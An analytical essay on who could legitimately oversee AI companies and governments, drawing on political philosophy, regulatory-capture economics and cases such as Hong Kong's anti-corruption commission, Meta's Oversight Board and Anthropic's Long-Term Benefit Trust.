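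The judge who protects rights starts with her belief that anyone injured by a product is entitled to seek a remedy, rather than with the $50 million. She believes the legislature can't trade this right away for a school budget, so she restores the right to sue. She would do so even if the data centres employed 90,000 people. But she finds no individual right to an independently chosen safety tester, so she lets the other change stand.

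The third judge protects fair procedure and offers no opinion on whether the amendment is good. In her view, the company may threaten to leave if it does so publicly. She objects that legislators acted on a secret threat and voted for a change that none of them had asked for or noticed. She cancels the whole amendment, orders the legislature to publish the company's demand and the drafting record, and requires a new vote. If legislators then knowingly pass the same text, she will uphold all of it, including the part that the rights judge struck out.

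One judge upholds the amendment, another strikes out half of it and the third sends it back for a vote. Nobody bribed or misled any of them, and better disclosure of their finances would not have changed their decisions. All three think that welfare, rights and fair procedure matter, and they disagree only about which comes first when these conflict.

John Rawls, the American political philosopher, hoped that political institutions could rest on principles acceptable to people with very different religions and philosophies. Such principles can settle some cases. If the company had paid the committee chair for his vote, all three judges would have cancelled the amendment, each for her own reasons. But in the case as described, a judge who used only the principles they share could not reach a ruling. She could toss a coin, which would involve no stake, prior side or moral doctrine, but she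 would not be judging the amendment.

A panel with one judge of each kind would at least make the disagreement visible. It would still need a rule for combining their votes, and somebody would have to decide how many judges of each kind to appoint.

### Better judgment as a reason to obey

People already obey imperfect judges, so an arbiter with a contested moral outlook might still deserve obedience. The best-known account of how it could is Joseph Raz's normal justification thesis, which tests whether following an authority helps people act better on the reasons they already have. Raz's *The Problem of Authority* uses the thesis to explain what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's.

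A pilot, for example, already has every reason not to hit another aircraft, but an air traffic controller can see planes that she can't. She therefore avoids collisions more reliably by following the controller's instructions than by relying on her own view of the sky. She also shouldn't weigh an instruction against her own guess, because that would bring back the errors she was trying to avoid. Himma's *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right* quotes Raz's claim that an authority's decision should *replace* some of the subject's own reasons instead of being added to them.

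Raz adds that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for yourself. A matchmaker might choose better husbands than most women do and still have no authority over whom they marry. Robert Wolff, a philosophical anarchist, thought that all authority conflicts with a person's duty to decide for herself what to do. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur, 2024) sets Wolff's argument against Raz's. The example of the pilot suggests that Raz is right in at least some cases, since she would hardly be acting more responsibly if she ignored the controller.

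On this account, an arbiter's authority can vary by person and by subject. She might have authority over a legislator who knows nothing about computer security, but not over an engineer who knows more than she does. She might have it on whether a model can help someone build a weapon, but not on how much a state should pay to keep 900 jobs. To be a single authority over both AI companies and governments, she would have to pass Raz's test repeatedly, on very different subjects.

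They would also need a way to tell whether she passed. Anyone can check controllers' records because collisions are easy to count, but nobody can count wrong moral rulings that way. An investigator would already have to know the correct rulings to learn whether the welfare judge rules correctly more often than a legislature does, and then the judge would be unnecessary. Peter argues in *Political Authority and Expertise* that political decisions often concern complex issues on which sufficiently robust expertise does not exist.

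Even where expertise exists, ordinary people have to identify the experts. *Authority and Expertise* treats obeying an expert as a remedy for a person's own unreliability, and concludes that obedience is justified only if a policy of obeying isn't unreliable in much the same way. Suppose a legislature defers to an arbiter because companies keep deceiving its members about AI. The same companies can deceive the members about whom to choose as arbiter, so the members may only end up making their mistake earlier, when they choose. Many of the people who know most about advanced models also work for the companies that need judging.

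Citizens could check whether an arbiter's factual predictions come true, whether she gives reasons that her opponents recognise as relevant, and whether she admits mistakes. If she did well, that would be decent evidence of competence and honesty, but it would not show that she was right to put welfare before rights.

Some critics think that Raz's test measures the wrong thing, even when the evidence is good. Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that the quality of decisions cannot fully explain the authority of democracy, and *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* also rejects the normal justification thesis as a test of democratic legitimacy. Lazar similarly objected that the choice about COVID-19 tracing software was not Google and Apple's to make, even if they chose well.

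### "What makes you boss?"

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the American philosopher David Estlund calls this complaint the expert/boss fallacy and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better what to do, but says it does not follow that those people may rule.

Estlund debated this question with the economist Bryan Caplan, who had suggested a panel of economists with power to review laws. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund accepts that there can be legitimate bosses and rejects only "because I know best" as the justification. His test is whether people could accept the claim of expertise from every reasonable point of view. It doesn't require agreement from people who are crazy or vicious. A panel of economists fails this test because a reasonable citizen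 could doubt that economists know best, even if they do.

A moral arbiter would find this test harder to pass than an economist would. Reasonable people disagree far more deeply about whether any given person understands right and wrong than about whether economists understand trade. By Estlund's standard, the welfare judge cannot demand obedience on the ground that welfare comes first, because the rights judge can reasonably object.

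Caplan objected in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best", if true, sounds a lot more satisfactory than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test was close to a circular defence of democracy. He has a point, because the test's result depends on which views count as reasonable. A theorist who counted enough views as reasonable could disqualify almost any ruler, including a majority.

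Estlund argues that democratic procedures have authority partly because they tend to produce better decisions than a random choice would. Reasonable people can accept that claim more easily than the claim that some particular group is wise. The claim is modest, but an arbiter above the legislature has to do better than democratic procedures in a way that the people she overrules could acknowledge.

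### Should judges overrule legislatures?

Many democracies already have something like a neutral moral authority. Their courts can strike down laws that violate individual rights, a power known as judicial review. The judges have secure jobs and usually no financial stake in their cases. They rule on moral questions that divide the public, such as abortion and free speech.

In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), the New Zealand philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that there is no reason to suppose courts protect rights better than democratic legislatures do, and that judicial review is democratically illegitimate whatever results it produces.

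Defenders of courts argue that judges reach better results because they hear about real individuals, work from a written list of rights and must publish their reasons. Waldron thinks each of these advantages is smaller than it looks. He contrasts the British parliamentary debates on abortion in the 1960s, in which members argued directly about the moral question, with the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Roe v. Wade*, much of which concerns precedent and the text of the Constitution. A judge may publish excellent reasons that have little to do with what people disagree about.

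On legitimacy, he starts from the fact that citizens who take rights seriously still disagree about what those rights are. Each citizen gets an equal say in an election, but when a court overrules the legislature, a few judges get a much larger say. The judges disagree about the same questions, so they too decide by majority vote, but with far fewer voters.

Waldron's argument assumes that a society's democratic institutions and courts work well, that most of its people are committed to rights, and that they disagree about rights in good faith. He accepts that the argument may not apply where these conditions don't hold.

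Advocates of a higher authority would attack Waldron's first assumption. In the data-centre case, legislators acted on a secret threat and passed text they hadn't read. If most AI legislation is made that way, the assumption fails and Waldron's conclusion no longer follows. But that wouldn't show that a higher authority would work. A legislature can also face heavy pressure from campaign money and lobbying and still function.

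The American legal scholar Richard Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, defends courts' power to strike down laws without claiming that judges understand rights better than legislators do. He proposes that legislatures and courts should each be able to veto a law that might reasonably be thought to violate fundamental rights, so that a bad law has to get past two bodies instead of one. Similarly, criminal trials make conviction difficult because jailing an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one.

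This helps only if blocking a good law is usually less serious than allowing a bad one, which is far from obvious for AI. The court's veto helps the campaign group because the amendment took a right away. If the original bill had passed instead, the developer's lawyers could have asked the same court to strike it down for violating the company's rights. An extra veto generally benefits whoever prefers no law, which in AI is often a company.

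In *A 'Hard Core' Case Against Judicial Review*, Hutchinson (2008) goes further than Waldron by doubting that anyone has reliable grounds for calling a decision about rights correct. He therefore thinks arguments about which institution gets better results are really arguments about process. If he is right, Raz's test could never support a moral arbiter. He is probably too sceptical, since the wrongness of slavery seems as secure as most things people claim to know.

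Rosalind Dixon takes a middle position, defending a weak form of judicial review for functioning democracies but allowing that a much stronger form may be justified where democracy has gone badly wrong. Britain has a weak form, in which a court can declare under the Human Rights Act that an Act of Parliament is incompatible with human rights, but the law stays in force unless Parliament changes it. A moral arbiter with this power could embarrass a legislature and force it to explain itself. Waldron's objection would be much weaker against such an arbiter, because voters' representatives would keep the final say.

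### A judge of the process only

The American legal scholar John Hart Ely proposed a different limit, under which judges could strike down laws only to protect the democratic process. He set out this approach in *Toward a Representation-reinforcing Mode of Judicial Review* (1978) and developed it two years later in his book *Democracy and Distrust*. It builds on a famous footnote in *United States v. Carolene Products*, a 1938 Supreme Court decision.

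Sullivan's *The Elysian fields of the law* quotes Ely's two aims, "clearing the channels of political change" and "facilitating the representation of minorities". People in power may block the channels, for instance by making it hard for their opponents to vote, speak or organise. Even when the channels are open, a majority that dislikes a small group may keep outvoting it and deny it protections that everyone else enjoys. A judge may step in in either case, but not merely because she dislikes the outcome, just as a football referee penalises fouls but doesn't disallow a goal because the wrong team scored it.

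The procedure judge in the data-centre case is close to Ely's ideal and avoids much of the trouble that the other two face. She doesn't have to weigh a job against a right to sue. She can answer Estlund's question by saying that she isn't the boss of what the law says, because legislators may pass the amendment again tomorrow. She can even offer Raz some evidence, since it is easier to tell whether legislators saw a document than whether they voted wisely.

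Ely also has a good reason for not leaving the process to the legislature. Legislators who redraw their own districts or write the rules on their own donations are judging their own case. Waldron is unpersuaded by this argument, because a court that rules on its own powers is also judging its own case. But at least for rules that affect legislators' seats, a judge with no seat to defend does seem a better choice than a legislator whose seat is in question.

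A judge who only referees the political process, as Ely proposed, still has to decide what counts as a foul. Campaign spending by AI companies and their investors is one example. In *Citizens United*, decided in 2010, the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the government may not limit independent election spending by corporations. The majority saw the limit as a restriction on political speech, which would block a channel of political change. The dissenters thought that unlimited corporate money could drown out other voices, which would also block a channel. Both sides could have claimed to be following Ely. Their disagreement was a moral one, about whether political equality means an equal freedom to speak or something nearer to an equal chance of being heard.

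The data-centre case raises other questions. The procedure judge let the company threaten to leave as long as it did so openly, but another judge might hold that no vote is fair when one company's departure could close a county's schools. She required legislators to know what the drafting tool had added, but did not address whether they should use a developer's model to draft bills at all. People in other states had no vote on the bill, though it affects them. If the judge treats them as an unrepresented minority, she could have to review almost every AI law on their behalf.

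Critics such as Laurence Tribe and Ronald Dworkin made this objection to Ely early on, arguing that a judge who enforces fair representation needs controversial values as much as one who enforces rights directly. To decide that a law reflects hostility to a minority, for example, she has to separate unfair hostility from justified disapproval. Laws against burglary burden a minority too, but nobody thinks the courts should strike them down, because disapproval of burglary is justified.

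Doerfler and Moyn (2022), in *The Ghost of John Hart Ely*, find little historical and no theoretical support for the common belief that judges are better than legislatures at protecting minorities and policing democracy. Their paper is about US courts rather than a new body designed for the purpose, but anyone proposing such a body would be making the same assumption about it, with even less of a record to support it.

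Ely's idea is most defensible in a reduced form. Nearly every moral outlook supports some procedural rules: votes must be counted honestly, nobody may buy them, legislators should have time to read what they are passing, and the public should know who asked for it. A judge who enforced only these rules would still rely on moral values, but ones that few people would openly reject. She would have cancelled the Friday amendment, but she would have to uphold it if the legislature passed the same text a week later after seeing the threat and the drafting record. Many people who want a moral authority over AI expect legislatures to pass such measures knowingly, and this judge could not stop them.

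## Who would guard the guardian?

Even a judge who only checks whether legislators have read a bill could take a bribe to say that they had. Someone has to watch her, and someone else has to watch the watcher. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that husbands set over their wives. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) contrasts Juvenal with Plato's *Republic*, where a character finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz thought the daily newspapers showed that guardians do need oversight, but he did not think it was hopeless.

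If a corrupt overseer is replaced with a more powerful one, people have more reason to corrupt the replacement. Nobody would pay much to corrupt an inspector who can only write a critical letter. If she can stop a company from releasing a model worth $1 billion to it, the company might pay her up to $1 billion to allow the release. An authority with power over every company and government would be the most valuable target.

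Hurwicz describes several ways for the chain of guards to end. Some rules need no guard, as when spikes slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. Some people are simply honest, and Hurwicz calls them "intervenors" if they also have the power, money or standing to discourage corruption in others. Voters can remove an elected supervisor who tolerates corrupt inspectors. Ambition can also lead officials to expose corruption. In one case he describes, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials caught them in a sting that advanced the officials' careers.

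He also suggests a circle of guards. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. Three guards are then enough, provided that being watched keeps them honest, which it wouldn't if all three agreed to share the treasure.

Hurwicz disputes the claim, sometimes made by economists, that well-designed rules enforce themselves. The claim relies on the idea of a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only her own strategy. Hurwicz argues that this reasoning covers only the moves that the rules allow. An overseer can also take a bribe, so whoever designs her job has to make that less attractive than doing the job properly.

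### Why industries often win

Voters do a poor job of guarding a regulator they never think about. George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and it works mainly for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that people now identify the article with the idea of "regulatory capture", although Stigler never used the phrase in it.

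Stigler's argument depends on how gains and losses are spread. He estimated that US quotas on imported oil cost $5 billion or more a year in higher prices. That was about $25 for each American, too little to make most people study oil policy, while the oil companies had a strong reason to defend the quotas. A legislator who denies favours to ten large industries will face ten well-funded opponents, and she can't easily win by uniting everyone who mildly opposes oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary naval shipyards.

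Some of Stigler's best evidence comes from the limits American states set on truck weights in the early 1930s, when the railways wanted to hold back a new competitor. He found that states allowed heavier trucks where farms had many trucks, and where long rail journeys made trucks less of a threat to the railways. States with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, but officials who cared only about the public might have done the same. When he tried to explain why some states licensed occupations such as barbers and dentists earlier than others, more than half of his statistical estimates were too uncertain to be useful.

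A retrospective in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article on regulation. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes a less absolute version from another economist, Sam Peltzman, in which a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms. For example, established drug companies can afford to prove that a new drug is safe and effective much more easily than small innovators can. Safety tests for AI models could similarly protect the public while keeping small developers out, so large companies' support for a rule is weak evidence about whether the rule is good.

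Stigler saw no point in preaching to regulators. He wanted to change their political support and reward them for things unrelated to their services to the industry.

### The price of an honest report

A fixed salary would follow Stigler's advice, but it keeps an overseer honest only if nobody else can reward her. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) examines what happens when she can make a private deal with the person she oversees. In his example, a factory owner can't tell good parts from faulty ones, so he relies on an engineer who tests a sample of a worker's output. The owner pays the engineer less when she reports many faults, and expects her to pass the penalty on to the worker.

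This works if the owner can see every payment. But if the engineer and the worker can make a secret deal, she will report few faults whatever she finds, and they will split the extra money. The owner learns nothing and would do better not to hire her. Tirole presents this as an extreme case. If the owner can later observe a sign of quality, such as customers' complaints, he can base the engineer's pay on that instead.

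*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) studies this problem in the case of a regulated company. The company knows its own costs, an agency sometimes discovers them, and Congress relies on the agency's report. If Congress doesn't know that the company is efficient, the company can profit by getting the more generous terms an inefficient one would need. The agency cannot forge evidence, but it can hide what it has found. Congress therefore has to reward the agency for reporting that the company is efficient, by at least as much as the company could offer the agency to stay silent.

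The company can't turn all of its gain into benefits for the agency. A bribe may lead to prosecution, and dinners are worth less to an official than the cash spent on them. If each dollar of benefit costs the company $5 to deliver, only a fifth of its gain can reach the agency.

Their condition has no term for getting caught, but it is easy to add one. Suppose an overseer has discovered that a company's AI model is dangerous, and let

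- S be the company's gain from a false clean verdict,
- k be the share of S that can reach her as favours,
- p be the chance that someone detects the false verdict,
- L be her loss if they do, and
- r be her reward for a true adverse report.

If she tells the truth, she gets r. If she hides what she found, she gets kS in favours and can expect to lose pL on average. Telling the truth is at least as good for her when r ≥ kS − pL, which is the same as

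r + pL ≥ kS.

Suppose the false verdict is worth $100 million to the company and k is 0.2, so that $20 million can reach the overseer. If the chance of detection is 10% and she gets no reward for honesty, L must be at least $200 million. (If detection also cost her the favours, L would still have to be $180 million.)

Hardly any official has $200 million to lose. An official who earns $300,000 a year and expects to work for another 20 years would lose $6 million in pay, so $20 million in favours would be worth more to her even if she were certain to be caught. With a 10% chance of being caught, her expected loss is $600,000, and self-interest would keep her honest only if k fell from 20% to 0.6%. The threat of prison would add a lot to L for most people, but a prosecutor would have to prove a deal that the two sides may never have put into words.

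### Changing the terms

Judging by these figures, lowering k often seems more practical than raising L. A cooling-off period makes a future job less valuable as a favour by barring an official, for a few years after she leaves, from working for the companies she oversaw. Moving inspectors between companies also helps because, Tirole argues, long relationships make secret deals easier to keep. But Laffont and Tirole list other favours that a cooling-off period would miss, including friendship, political help through elected officials, and a company's willingness not to criticise the agency in public. They also warn that restrictions on later jobs have serious drawbacks where expertise is scarce.

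Repeat checks raise p. A second inspector can re-examine a random sample of verdicts, without the companies or the original inspectors knowing which ones she will choose. Such checks were among the reforms that made pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat report more honestly. Whistleblower rewards also raise p, by giving a company's engineers a reason to reveal what the overseer hid. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in larger cases.

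Paying the overseer for adverse reports raises r, but it may encourage her to invent faults. Laffont and Tirole avoid this by assuming she can't forge evidence. In practice, someone would have to confirm a report before paying for it. L rises if a dishonest overseer loses her pension or goes to prison.

Laffont and Tirole's main remedy is to reduce S. In their model, Congress gives an inefficient company weaker incentives to cut its costs, so that an efficient one gains less by pretending to be inefficient. The public pays higher prices as a result. A regulator could try something similar by splitting a $100 million decision about an AI model into ten smaller ones, each with a different inspector. Only $2 million in favours would then be available at each stage, and the necessary L would fall from $200 million to $20 million. This would delay the release, and it would work only if a refusal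 at one stage did not block the others.

Rival lobbies can help keep each other in check, but they do not always want the truth to come out. A companion paper with almost the same title, Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1988), considers regulatory hearings at which advocacy groups can challenge an agency that sides with industry. In one version of the original model, however, residents who suffer from a company's pollution benefit when Congress knows less about the company's costs, because Congress then orders less production. The company also benefits from Congress's ignorance, so better-organised residents can increase its profits.

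The honesty condition leaves out sincere bias. An overseer who believes that AI companies are nearly always right may clear a dangerous model without taking a bribe, and a larger penalty won't make her examine it more closely. The condition also leaves out threats, ignorance, and the people Hurwicz was counting on, who would refuse $20 million because taking it is wrong.

It doesn't remove the regress either. Somebody else has to discover the false verdict and be willing to report it for p to be above zero, and somebody has to be willing to punish her for L to be above zero. A company can offer favours to these people too. Laffont and Tirole stop the regress by assuming that Congress is benevolent, which they acknowledge is an oversimplification.

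### What several overseers add

A company has to pay more people to corrupt a panel than a single guardian. If nine members decide by majority vote, it needs five of them, and $20 million in favours split five ways is $4 million each. With a 10% chance of detection and no reward for honesty, each member would need to stand to lose $40 million to be deterred, compared with $200 million for a single guardian.

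A panel also makes capture less likely if its members are really separate. Suppose each has a 20% chance of capture, and nothing that happens to one affects another. The chance that at least three members of a panel of five end up captured is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058, or 5.8%.

If each member of a nine-person panel has an independent 20% chance of being captured, the chance that at least five are captured is 2.0%. But if they all depend on one funder, or get all their information from the same company, they may all go wrong together. The chance of a captured majority then stays near 20%, however many members the panel has.

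Most panels would be somewhere in between. In the middle column below, a shared funder has a 10% chance of capturing every member. If that doesn't happen, outsiders may still capture members separately, at a rate that keeps each member's overall chance of capture at 20%.

| Members | Majority captured, if members are separate | Majority captured, with a 10% chance of joint capture | Majority captured, if all go together |
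|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% | 20% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% | 20% |

If there is a 10% chance that all of a panel's members are captured together, adding members cannot reduce the risk of capture below 10%, even if the panel has a thousand of them. Anyone designing such a panel should therefore find it a second source of money and information before adding more members. A panel of AI models that make the same mistakes would have a similar problem.

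The voting rule matters as well. If an adverse finding needs all nine votes, a company can block it by capturing one member, and the chance that at least one of the nine is captured is 87%. Adding members also raises the risk of a captured majority if each member is more likely than not to be captured. If each has a 60% chance of capture, a majority of nine is captured 73% of the time.

### Two real guardians

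Iran's Guardian Council and Hong Kong's Independent Commission Against Corruption both have real power over other officials, and both sit partly outside ordinary politics.

| | Guardian Council | Hong Kong commission |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | The supreme leader picks six clerics; parliament elects six lawyers nominated by the head of the judiciary | Beijing appoints the commissioner, whom Hong Kong's chief executive nominates |
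| Who pays it? | The state | The government, through a budget that the legislature approves |
| What can it see? | Bills and candidates' records | Complaints, witnesses and, with a court's permission, bank records |
| What can it compel? | It can block bills and candidates | It can search and arrest; the justice secretary controls prosecutions |
| Who can remove its members? | The supreme leader can dismiss the clerics | Beijing can dismiss the commissioner on the chief executive's recommendation |

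Iran's Guardian Council has the job of keeping laws consistent with Islam and the constitution. It also decides who may run for president, for parliament and for the Assembly of Experts, an elected body of clerics that chooses the supreme leader and can dismiss him. In 2021 the Council allowed seven of 592 applicants to run for president. In 2024 it barred former president Hassan Rouhani from running again for the Assembly, where he had served for more than two decades.

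These appointments form a circle. The supreme leader chooses half of the Council and appoints the head of the judiciary, who nominates the other half. The Council then decides which candidates Iranians may elect to the Assembly, the only body that can dismiss the leader. Hurwicz assumed free voting when he suggested that voters could be the top guardians, but in Iran the guardians limit whom the voters can choose. Iran's circle also differs from the one Hurwicz described, in which each guard watches another, because each of Iran's guards helps to select another and so they have less reason to disagree.

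US and Israeli strikes killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, on 28 February 2026. An interim council of three took over his duties until the Assembly could select a successor, according to Shafaq News' *Iran names IRGC chief, appoints jurist to Leadership Council after Khamenei killing*. One of the three was the cleric Alireza Arafi. Arafi had been a member of the Assembly, and Khamenei had picked him for the Guardian Council in 2019, according to AP's *Iran names third member to leadership council that will govern the country* (2026).

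By August, Khamenei's son Mojtaba was supreme leader. Reuters' *Who is Iran's Mohsen Rezaei, the hardliner appointed to key security role* (2026) describes him as a close ally of the country's new security chief. A wartime succession is weak evidence about how succession works in normal times, but Khamenei or his appointees had chosen or screened everyone with a formal role in this one.

The honesty condition explains little of this. The leader can choose Council members who sincerely agree with him, so nobody needs to bribe them. The Council also differs from unelected courts elsewhere that overrule elected politicians, though its defenders might compare them. A US president can't dismiss a Supreme Court justice after appointing her, and she doesn't screen the candidates who run against him.

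Hong Kong created its commission because the police could not be trusted to investigate themselves. In 1973 Peter Godber, a chief superintendent with far more money than his salary could explain, fled to Britain while the force's anti-corruption office was investigating him. The following year the governor, Murray MacLehose, set up the commission outside the police force and had it report directly to him. Britain sent Godber back, and a Hong Kong court jailed him for four years.

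The commission could use a law that made it a crime for officials to have wealth they could not satisfactorily explain. This raised p, because investigators no longer had to prove each bribe. By 1977 the investigators were threatening the careers and freedom of many police officers. That October, thousands of officers protested, and some forced their way into the commission's offices and assaulted its staff. MacLehose gave way within days, announcing that the commission would not normally pursue offences committed before 1977, except in cases already under way or particularly serious ones.

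The police had put pressure on the commission by frightening the governor, not by offering it favours. The governor was the commission's only superior and needed the police to keep order, so its independence from them did not help much. Even so, the commission survived and later broke up the syndicates through which officers had collected bribes. The amnesty may have helped, since it gave officers with old offences less reason to keep fighting.

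Outside committees now watch the commission. One, made up mostly of people from outside government, reviews its investigations and advises on whether to close them, which makes it harder to drop a case quietly as a favour. Another monitors complaints against its staff. The commission can in turn investigate the officials who oversee it, so the arrangement is closer to Hurwicz's circle than anything in Iran. The commission brought a case against Donald Tsang, a former chief executive. A jury convicted him of misconduct in 2017, but Hong Kong's highest court overturned the conviction two years later.

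But the chief executive appoints the members of these committees. In 2016 the commissioner, Simon Peh, removed the acting head of investigations while the commission was examining a payment to Leung Chun-ying, who was then chief executive. Peh said the decision was his alone and Leung denied any part in it, but outsiders had no good way to check. A committee that reviews case files can question why investigators closed a case, but it can't protect the head of investigations from being removed.

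### Independence against accountability

Anyone who can dismiss a corrupt overseer can usually dismiss an honest one whose findings they dislike. Suppose a governing party would sack the $300,000-a-year official for an adverse report on a company it favours. Her reward for honesty, r, is then minus $6 million, so she has a reason to keep quiet even if the company offers her nothing. Making her independent, so that nobody can dismiss her, removes that threat. It also makes her less accountable, because she would keep her job after taking a bribe and much of L would disappear.

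A long, non-renewable term is a reasonable compromise. The overseer doesn't have to please anyone to be reappointed, although she may start thinking about her next job as the term runs out. The rules can also limit dismissal to listed kinds of misconduct and require a hearing before people who did not appoint her and whom she does not judge.

Another approach would hold her accountable for how she works, but not for what she decides. She would have to publish her reasons, declare her contacts with companies and open her files to outside reviewers, as the Hong Kong commission does with its committee. This would expose many corrupt decisions without letting politicians rewrite honest ones. The distinction is hard to maintain, though, because a company that loses will nearly always complain, sometimes correctly, that the investigation was careless.

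This compromise is easier for an arbiter with limited authority. One that judged only AI companies could answer to a court or legislature that it had no power over. An arbiter above companies, courts and legislatures would judge nearly everyone who might remove it, and if it were protected from all of them, only its own members could discipline it.

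## What happens when companies create their own overseers?

A company can create an overseer in months, without waiting for a legislature, and can give it real power. The company also picks the first members, writes the rules and decides who may change them later. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have run the most important experiments. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit whose board still controls the business that makes ChatGPT.

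| | Meta's Oversight Board | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI's non-profit board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | Meta chose many of the first members; the Board now recruits its own | Anthropic's board chose the first trustees; trustees now elect new ones | Existing directors elect new ones |
| Who pays it? | Meta, through a separate trust | Anthropic says the trustees have no financial interest in the company | Its wealth is mostly shares in the business it oversees |
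| What can it see? | Case records that Meta supplies | Notice of some major decisions, and whatever else the company shares | Its safety chair gets the same information as the business's directors |
| What can it compel? | Meta must restore or remove a particular post, and must reply to advice | It can elect and remove four of seven directors | It can replace every director of the business, and its safety committee can halt releases |
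| Who can remove its members? | The trustees who manage its money, for misconduct but not for rulings | Fellow trustees, when a one-year term ends | Fellow directors |

In all three cases, insiders picked the first members, who could then pick people like themselves. A company can therefore influence an overseer for years after it gives up the power to appoint its members.

### A court for posts

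Facebook, now Meta, announced the Oversight Board in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and false stories about elections badly damaged its reputation. The Board began work in 2020, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*.

Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that funds the Oversight Board. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take the money back after a ruling it dislikes, but it can refuse to add more. Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*, puts Meta's contributions at more than $280 million, or roughly $1.4 million for each binding ruling, though the money also pays for policy advice. In May 2026 Meta promised to fund the Board through 2028 without disclosing the amount. It had transferred only part of the 2028 money while Meta and the Board discussed the Board's future.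 Owono, who sits on the Board, writes in Just Security that this dependence has not compromised its independence. The Board's public criticism of Meta supports her claim, but its members know that Meta decides whether the Board will exist in 2029.

The Board's most famous ruling concerned Donald Trump, whom Facebook suspended indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The Board agreed with the suspension but objected that Facebook had set no time limit or criteria for ending it. It gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty, and the company replaced the indefinite suspension with a two-year one.

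Rulings on single posts can't do much when a company's users post billions of items a day. The Board's wider influence has to come from its recommendations, which Meta must answer but may reject. Meta had responded to 326 of them by the end of 2025, according to its own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). Two Board members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), say in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part.

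That figure sounds better than it is. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gives a similar one, 74% of 317 recommendations, which counts those that are "implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does". A recommendation can therefore count before Meta has finished acting on it, or when Meta would have done the same thing without the Board. An appendix to Meta's report for the second half of 2025 lists 89 recommendations. Meta had completed 21 of them, 49 were in progress, 17 were long-term projects and two would get no further updates. The appendix presumably leaves out recommendations that Meta had closed earlier, so the overall completion rate should be higher than 21 in 89.

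Some of the changes are useful. Meta started labelling content made or altered with AI, and now gives users more specific notices when it removes their posts after a government complaint.

The Board had much less influence over Meta's biggest change of policy. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would end its US fact-checking programme and loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. The Board sharply criticised the changes in April but had no power to stop them. Meta replaced the US fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system of user-written comments, and later asked the Board for advice on extending it to other countries.

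Yoshino and Lemos argue that AI developers should accept bodies like the Oversight Board before a disaster forces them to. They want such a body to have money that the company can't take back, members from around the world who can't be dismissed without cause, and published reasons for its decisions. They also want it to apply an outside standard that the company can't rewrite when it becomes inconvenient, as the Oversight Board does with international human rights law.

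Meta's Oversight Board has something to gain from promoting its own model, because it has been trying to get work with AI companies. Its governing documents would have to change first, and Meta hasn't moved forward with this. The Board therefore needs help from the company it oversees to find a second source of money.

Rulings on posts are also easy to obey. Meta can restore a wrongly deleted video in seconds, at almost no cost. A developer ordered to hold back an AI model might lose billions of dollars by complying, and if it had already released a dangerous one, no later ruling would undo the harm. A developer could accept binding rulings on individual chatbot answers and look accountable while keeping every major decision to itself.

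### Who can overrule Anthropic's trustees?

In most companies the shareholders elect the directors, who hire and supervise the chief executive. But Anthropic created a special share, Class T, which pays nothing but lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes the trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In April 2026 they appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, as a director.

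Anthropic's trustees can't block a model themselves. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that they have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to the filing. If they thought a release was dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors, or replace them and hope the new ones acted in time. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's original description of the arrangement, says the company expects the trustees to concentrate on long-range issues, such as making sure its leaders have a reason to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market.

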